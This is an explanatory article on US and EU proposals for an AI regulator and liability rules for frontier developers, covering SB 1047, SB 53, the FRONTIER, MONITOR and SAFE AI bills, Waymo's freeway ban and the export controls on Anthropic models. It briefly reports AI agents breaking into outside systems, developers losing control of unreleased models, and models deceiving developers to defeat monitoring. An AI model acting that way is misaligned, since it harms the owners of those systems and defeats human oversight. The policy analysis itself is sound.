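# Proposals for an AI authority and strict liability for AI developers and researchers

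## What is being proposed, and the legal terms it uses

An AI authority and strict liability for AI developers are two legal ways to control the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. An AI authority is a public body whose main task is to regulate AI development by setting and enforcing rules. In the stronger proposals, a company needs a licence from the authority before it can train or release a model. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for harm caused by their activity or product, even if they were not careless. The authority acts before anyone is hurt, while strict liability applies afterwards, when a victim claims compensation. The prospect of paying may also make a company more careful beforehand.

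Road traffic law combines the two approaches. The state tests drivers and inspects cars before it allows them on the road, and a court decides who pays after a collision. Inspectors can check only for dangers that somebody has thought of, whereas a court can order payment for an accident that nobody foresaw. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if victims can trace the harm to that company and it has the money to pay. A legislature can adopt either approach without the other, and most of the laws and bills described below rely mainly on one.

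### Four rules about who pays

Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, a person pays only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable, but a driver who was watching the road and travelling at a sensible speed usually is not liable if the collision happened because a tyre in good condition burst. The cyclist has to prove what the driver did wrong.

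Under product liability, the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm only if a defect in the product caused it. Suppose the handle of a new kettle snaps because of a flaw in the moulding, and the water scalds the buyer. In most US states the manufacturer must pay even if its quality control was excellent. If the claim is about the kettle's design or its warning label, courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is close to the question they ask in a negligence case.

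Under full strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many jurisdictions for any injury it causes, whatever precautions the owner took. US common law applies the same rule to "abnormally dangerous activities", such as blasting with explosives, which remain risky even when people take reasonable care. The victim must still prove that they were injured and that the tiger or the explosion caused the injury. Lawyers also use "strict" for the manufacturer's liability in the kettle case, so a proposal for "strict liability for AI" may mean liability for all the harm a system causes, or only for harm caused by a defect.

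Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the parties responsible for the harm. Suppose a plumber and an electrician each make a mistake in the same flat, and together the mistakes cause $90,000 of damage. The owner can collect the whole $90,000 from the plumber, who must then pursue the electrician for the electrician's share. If the electrician is bankrupt, the plumber bears the loss, not the owner. A legislature can attach this rule to negligence or to strict liability. The rule matters for AI because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third deploy it, and a victim may be unable to tell which company contributed most to an accident.

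### Frontier developers and the stages of their work

Most of the proposals aim at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own test for companies to apply to themselves. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The European Union's thresholds are lower, and its regulators can also designate smaller models directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic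 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Computing power is easy to measure, and a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Critics of an earlier California bill that used the same threshold warned that it might cover routine development and miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). The legislature expected the threshold to need changing, so the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions.

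A model passes through three stages, and proposals differ in where they place their duties.

Training comes first and has two parts. In pretraining, the model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Internal use follows, when only the developer's staff have access to the model and use it for research, programming or tests. Release gives outsiders access, either through a service that runs on the developer's computers or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or alter it.

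SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), never became law, but it would have attached separate duties to these stages. Before training began, a developer would have needed protection against theft and misuse, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, and again before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill would have prohibited such use or release if an unreasonable risk remained.

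SB 53 regulates internal use more lightly. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish its report on a new model until release. The text in AGORA requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must also send a summary of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

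The choice of stage matters in practice because a model can do damage before its release. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, together with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). They complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment. A licence required only for release would not cover such cases, but a liability rule could if it is worded to cover harm from a model still inside the company.

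### From law reviews to Congress

The idea of combining an AI authority with a liability rule is about a decade old. In 2016 the legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems, with strict liability for the makers of systems it had not certified. At about the same time, *An FDA for Algorithms*, by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, argued for a federal agency that would approve certain algorithms before they reached the market, but neither plan became law.

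AI licensing entered mainstream politics in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models. In the same year, the European Union revised its draft AI Act to cover generative models, and governments met in Britain for a first summit on AI safety.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer call it the first US state or federal bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models (versions adjusted with additional data) if the fine-tuning was large enough and cost the developer more than $10 million. The bill addressed mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.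 It also addressed mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 contained mild versions of both instruments. Its nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations such as the yearly update of the computing threshold, but developers would not have needed the board's permission to train or release anything. The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care, which is the test for negligence, not strict liability. A court could have weighed the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

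Under the California Legislature's bill, the state attorney general would have brought the lawsuits. A violation that caused injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, would have carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus any damages. A court could have imposed joint and several liability only on affiliated companies that had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. Contracts that shifted the developer's liability to its customers would have been void.

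Even so, the new liability was among the bill's most disputed parts. Phillips-Robins and Singer also list the shutdown requirement, which worried people who publish open models, and a requirement that cloud providers find out which customers meant to train large models, which raised fears of surveillance. Critics also objected to the computing threshold, and they were partly right. State officials could have changed the number from 2027 onwards, but the bill didn't let them replace computing power with a better measure of danger.

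Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued in the veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not object to liability as such in the message, so the veto is weak evidence that the bill failed because of liability.

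Legislators nevertheless moved away from it. In 2025 California, New York and Michigan all considered frontier bills built on transparency, a change that Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute partly to the fight over SB 1047. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which left the states free to continue. Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and frontier developers of any size to report critical safety incidents, in most cases within 15 days. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the announcement from the governor's office, mentions a civil penalty for noncompliance, which the attorney general enforces. A company thus breaks this law by failing to disclose or by departing from its own framework, and causing harm is not in itself a violation.

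New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version brings key definitions closer to California's and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS surveyed the state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest approaches had made little headway while moderate ones had become law. This is a fair description of the first half of 2026 but fits the second half less well.

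The federal position began to shift in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered having the government review such models before release, but its June order set up only a voluntary scheme. In July, members of both parties introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in the House. It likewise relied on transparency, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

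In a series of incidents, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) then broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that paired a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. "Duty of care" is a term from negligence law, so even this tougher draft did not impose strict liability. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A week later Kahn reported that strict liability itself was gaining a lot of support, and linked its appeal to the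 incidents and to warnings from the companies' own executives that worse was coming.

In early December 2026, three major frontier AI bills were before Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. It reports that the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

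Most of these texts place liability on companies. SB 1047 defined a developer as a "person" who carries out the initial training of a model, and "person" included individuals. But a developer had to spend more than $100 million on training a model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one that the bill already covered, and few individuals could afford either. The California Legislature added smaller penalties for auditors and for operators of large computing clusters, and protected employees as whistleblowers without making them liable for their employer's models. The SAFE draft also refers to developers. Proposals that mention "liability for researchers" therefore go beyond most drafts, and it is unsettled whether an individual scientist or a university should ever owe compensation.

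## How a national AI authority would work

The three federal bills of late 2026 would each place an AI authority in the US Commerce Department, but they differ on who tests a model and what must happen before its release. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has a July version and a later revision. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy sponsor the SAFE AI Act draft. The table compares the bills as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

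| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
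| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | None | None | The authority could require them |

The July version of FRONTIER sets out its procedures in the most detail, so many of the numbers below come from it. The revision may have changed some of those numbers.

That version grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had published about seven weeks earlier. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers. Charlie Bullock, a researcher there, later called FRONTIER the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions published by Trahan's office, though several of the people in it also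 wanted changes.

### Who is covered

Suppose a company has earned $8 billion and spent $20 billion on AI over the past three years, and plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this is a frontier model because it passes the threshold of 10^26 operations, which California's SB 53 also uses. The company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training the model.

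The company's size then determines how many duties it has. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The company in the example belongs to the top group, which would probably contain about five firms. A developer must pass both tests, so a start-up that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest group. Developers in that group have to report on their models and on incidents but don't need an audit. The Great American AI Act had a wider gap, because even its basic category of frontier developer required more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that act, the same start-up would have had no duties as a frontier developer.

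The weakest part of the coverage rule is the computing threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under the July text, a company that has crossed the threshold once is a frontier developer, but its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. The company could leave out a highly capable model that took 6 × 10^25 operations. A company that had never crossed the threshold would have no duties, however capable its models were.

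The July text also makes this hard to correct. The head of the new office must consider improvements in algorithms when reviewing the threshold but can only raise it, even though better algorithms call for lowering it. If a new training method needs a quarter of the computing power for the same result, the threshold has to fall from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 to keep covering equally capable models.

The European Union's lower threshold is 10^25 operations, above which its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The European Commission designates smaller models based on their capabilities or reach. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill that sorted AI systems into four levels of concern and would have created a new agency to issue permits for the more dangerous ones.

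A threshold based on capability comes closest to measuring the danger the law is meant to address. A test might show, for example, whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. But nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained, so the authority can't use the result to decide who needs permission to start training. A developer that wants to avoid the heavier duties also has a reason not to test thoroughly.

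Entity-based regulation covers a company because of its size or spending and applies to all of its advanced AI work. Officials can check a company's accounts without knowing anything about its models, and a company remains covered if it finds a more efficient training method. The July text already contains a usable measure, which counts all spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it. But a small firm could adapt an open-weight model for a dangerous purpose without reaching the spending threshold, much as Governor Newsom warned when vetoing SB 1047.

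Kaplan's figures support covering big companies based on their AI spending, since only a few companies spend so much and they would otherwise have powerful models that the law does not cover. For small developers, the Commission's power to designate individual models is better than a lower computing threshold, which would also cover many harmless models.

### Registration and published plans

The authority has to know which companies the law covers and how they handle risk. Under the July version of FRONTIER, large and very large developers would enter a public register. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the registrations, write the rules and license the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). In the EU, a developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must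 do so before training ends if it already knows that the model will reach it.

The company in the example would then publish a safety framework. It must explain which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Every year it must hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the framework. If it significantly changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish a justification. The first framework is due a year after the law takes effect, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

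Before the framework is due, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules, covering the framework's minimum contents, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The public must have a chance to comment on all three. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text does little more than create the Under Secretary's post in a definition. It authorises no budget, grants no special hiring powers and gives very limited power to charge fees. The government would have to find and appoint somebody, who would then have to build an office and write the rules in what remained of the six months.

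The Great American AI Act would have built on an existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the act would have established CAISI in statute, and CAISI would have written voluntary security guidelines. Using an existing body would probably have saved time, but binding rules would still have had to be written, which can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

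### Evaluation

FRONTIER and MONITOR would both use independent verification organisations, private bodies that examine developers under government supervision. The July version of FRONTIER requires only very large developers to retain one. The verifier examines the company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, a broader review than testing a single model.

An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out its tests and methods, its procedure for correcting faults, the qualifications of its staff, and how it will keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

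The main incentive for verifiers is the risk of losing their licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if a verifier's methods become obsolete, if it loses its independence, or if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report suspected faults in writing.

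Andrew Freedman, the head of the organisation Fathom, supports a competitive market of verifiers because, he argues, fixed rules can't keep pace with AI. But a developer that can choose among verifiers may prefer a lenient one. The July text partly addresses this by forbidding a developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, though the developer may still pay for the audit. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the auditing and data-sharing rules in the earlier draft could expose trade secrets.

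SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Their income would not depend on the developer, and they could see a model months before the public. But the government would need enough specialists to follow several companies at once, and it would have to compete with those companies to hire them. Close contact can also weaken an inspector's independence. US aviation regulators went beyond close contact and delegated certification work to Boeing's own employees.

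In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also praised the idea of independent monitors inside companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. Some outside checking will probably start before any bill passes. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

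Another option under discussion is a body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for US securities brokers, inspects them and fines them, under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version could raise money from developers and pay salaries that the civil service can't match. Because the companies it inspected would also fund it, its independence would depend heavily on how closely the government supervised it.

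### Safety standards

Evaluators also need a standard for how safe a model must be, and the July version of FRONTIER uses a balancing test. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

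A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage has an expected loss of $500 million. It could pass the balancing test if its developer expects it to bring $2 billion of benefits, but a rule that set a maximum probability for a disaster of that size might forbid it. The balancing test also depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well, and the people who benefit may not be the people who suffer the disaster.

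Under the July text, verifiers would apply this test, and developers would write their own frameworks within the minimum requirements. The coalition led by ARI objected to this general approach in September and urged the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set mandatory safety standards. The SAFE AI draft meets that demand, but the revised FRONTIER Act does not.

Government standards are harder to write for AI than for brakes or boilers. Engineers can agree on how much pressure a boiler must withstand, but they have no comparable measure of whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions. An early standard may therefore test what is easy to measure. This is a good reason to let the authority revise its standards quickly, but a weaker reason for having no standards, because developers face the same uncertainty when they write their own.

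### Approval or refusal

MONITOR would require approval before release, so the company in the example would finish its tests, apply, and wait for a decision. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so practice would change less than the law would.

OpenAI has proposed a federal scheme in which CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Suppose the agency can evaluate ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. Under a licensing law, five models wait, and some of them may be useful and harmless. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could release those five without a completed evaluation. Staff shortages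 would therefore hurt the public under OpenAI's proposal, whereas under a licensing law they would hurt developers, who would at least have a reason to support a larger budget for the authority.

A legislature can also forbid dangerous releases without requiring developers to get approval first. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company has to decide for itself whether such a ban applies, and the state can act only if it learns that the company decided wrongly.

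Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it.

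Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. A law that lists the only grounds for blocking a model can prevent the government from acting on other grounds. Anthropic defended the draft as a version of policies it had advocated openly since June. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

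Anthropic's draft is weaker mainly because FRONTIER covers more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and requires its verifiers to prove their independence to get a licence. The July version of FRONTIER uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion as Anthropic's draft. It also makes its emergency procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, so part of Hashim's objection applies to it as well. Under either text, an agent that broke into one company's servers and copied its data would probably not justify a block, even if its developer had clearly lost control of it.

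### Use inside the company

The company in the example may use its model for months before asking to release it. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, and the July version of FRONTIER, like SB 53, does not count internal use as deployment. The developer must describe in its framework how it decides on internal use, but nobody outside the company has to approve the decision. SAFE AI would close most of this gap by having models tested before internal deployment, but it would not cover a model that escaped during training or the test.

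Internal use also matters because companies use their models to develop the next ones. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

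To enforce a limit on growth, the authority would need a measure of capability that stays meaningful from one model to the next. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, so it would miss much of the growth. To slow progress, the authority would have to monitor research as well as data centres, which would require far more access to companies than checking computing power alone.

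A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would not give CAISI the power to slow developers down, but the limits in the SAFE AI draft would depend on this kind of measurement.

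### Monitoring after release

Monitoring continues once customers have the model. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer must carry out a new risk assessment for a significant change, such as publishing the model's parameters or letting customers fine-tune it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include theft of the parameters, loss of control over the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to defeat monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

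Most of these events count even if nobody has been hurt, so the authority can learn from near misses. But the authority depends on the company to notice an incident and report it honestly. The July text gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents or question witnesses, so if a company files a short and misleading report, the authority might learn nothing more.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to use its powers of investigation since August 2026. It can require documents from a developer and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers do not need the office's approval before release, so the EU has less control at that stage than MONITOR would give. The EU is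 better able to find out what happened after release than the July version of FRONTIER would allow.

### Halt orders and penalties

In an emergency, the authority may have to stop a model immediately. The July version of FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company would get a rapid hearing, where the government would have to prove its case.

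The Secretary could order any frontier developer to stop, but might not be warned of a risk in time. Verifiers would have to refer an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours, but only the handful of very large developers would have to retain a verifier. Other frontier developers would report their own incidents, and the Under Secretary would not have to pass these reports on to the Secretary.

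A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. Ignoring a 45-day order for all 45 days could cost $450 million. The earlier draft set the penalty at $1 million per violation. In the EU the maximum is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A percentage-based maximum rises with a company's turnover, whereas Congress would have to keep raising a fixed maximum for it to have the same effect on growing companies.

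In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, the SAFE AI sponsors promise civil penalties and an emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger". The draft also has a separate title on developers' liability to third parties. Hashim and colleagues report that the power to halt models would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to begin. In the meantime, the Secretary would have to decide on halt orders without the embedded evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence.

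A halt order works best against a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people may already have copies and can keep running them, so the authority can reliably stop an open-weight model only before its release.

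## A dedicated authority or existing regulators

Congress could also leave AI to the agencies that already regulate medicines, cars and banks. These sectoral regulators have inspectors, legal powers and long experience in their fields, and many of their rules apply whether or not a company uses AI. For example, an employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks US civil rights law even if software made the decision.

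But each agency can act only within its own field. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a Dartmouth College student proposal by Verma, Salha and colleagues, points out that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive uses of AI only as a matter of consumer protection or competition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, publishes a framework for managing AI risks, but companies don't have to follow it.

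### Medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical product off the market. A company that wants to sell software for detecting cancer on scans normally needs the agency's permission first, and the evidence it must supply depends on the risk. For a moderate-risk device, the company usually shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The riskiest devices generally need clinical evidence of their own. The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Since 2022 it has also had statutory power to approve planned changes in advance, so a company can retrain its software within agreed limits without applying again.

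The FDA's authority over a product depends on what its maker intends it to do. A general-purpose chatbot isn't usually a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. If a company builds a diagnostic tool on top of a general-purpose model, the FDA can examine the tool, but it doesn't license the underlying model and couldn't stop that model from helping somebody attack a bank.

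### Driverless cars

Federal and state regulators divide the work on driverless cars. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and oversees recalls afterwards. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would also require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe. They would not need a regulator to approve it, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that the bill would override state restrictions and that a House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February.

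California, by contrast, requires permits. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules in April. A company must test with a safety driver in the car, and then without one, before it applies to carry the public. For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase and prepare a safety case. The department can later restrict where, how fast and in what weather the fleet drives.

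Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into construction zones, and later resumed them, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 5 November, three more robotaxis entered a construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

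The DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, but the company can still use ordinary streets (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too.

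The federal recalls followed on 19 November and covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo had no final remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned robotaxis that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, and Waymo had already updated their software.

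Software updates don't always work, however. NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's robotaxis from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

A short test would probably miss failures this rare. If each of the 4,488 vehicles drove 100 miles a day, the eight incidents in October and early November would amount to about one for every 2 million miles. A test of 50,000 miles would have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of including one. California could respond within a week because it had kept the power to change the permit and because the failures happened in public. An AI authority would need a similar power over AI systems after their release, but many of the failures it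 looked for would happen on private computers.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

When the Commerce Department became worried about two Anthropic models in June 2026, it had no comparable permit to amend, so it used export-control law. In a letter on 12 June, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

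Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that a trusted company had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes a narrow method that exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. According to Reuters, the letter gave another reason, the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

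The department's legal case was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

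Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rules on access by foreigners inside the country cover the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user receives answers and never sees the model's weights. The same rules exclude the compiled version of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that users can train a rival model on Fable's answers, but that exclusion makes the reply weak.

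On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The second letter referred to "significant progress" in the talks and to Anthropic's promise to work with the government on release protocols, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

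Existing law let the government take a frontier model off the market within hours, but it did not provide a safety standard, a public explanation or a way to limit the order to the dangerous use. California could ban Waymo from freeways and still allow it on other roads, whereas the Commerce letter led to a worldwide shutdown.

### Britain's sectoral approach

The United Kingdom has chosen to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new one for AI. A 2023 government white paper gave them shared principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness, to apply within their own fields. The medicines regulator deals with medical AI, and the financial regulators with AI in banks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and advises ministers, but it can't compel a company to submit a model or correct a fault.

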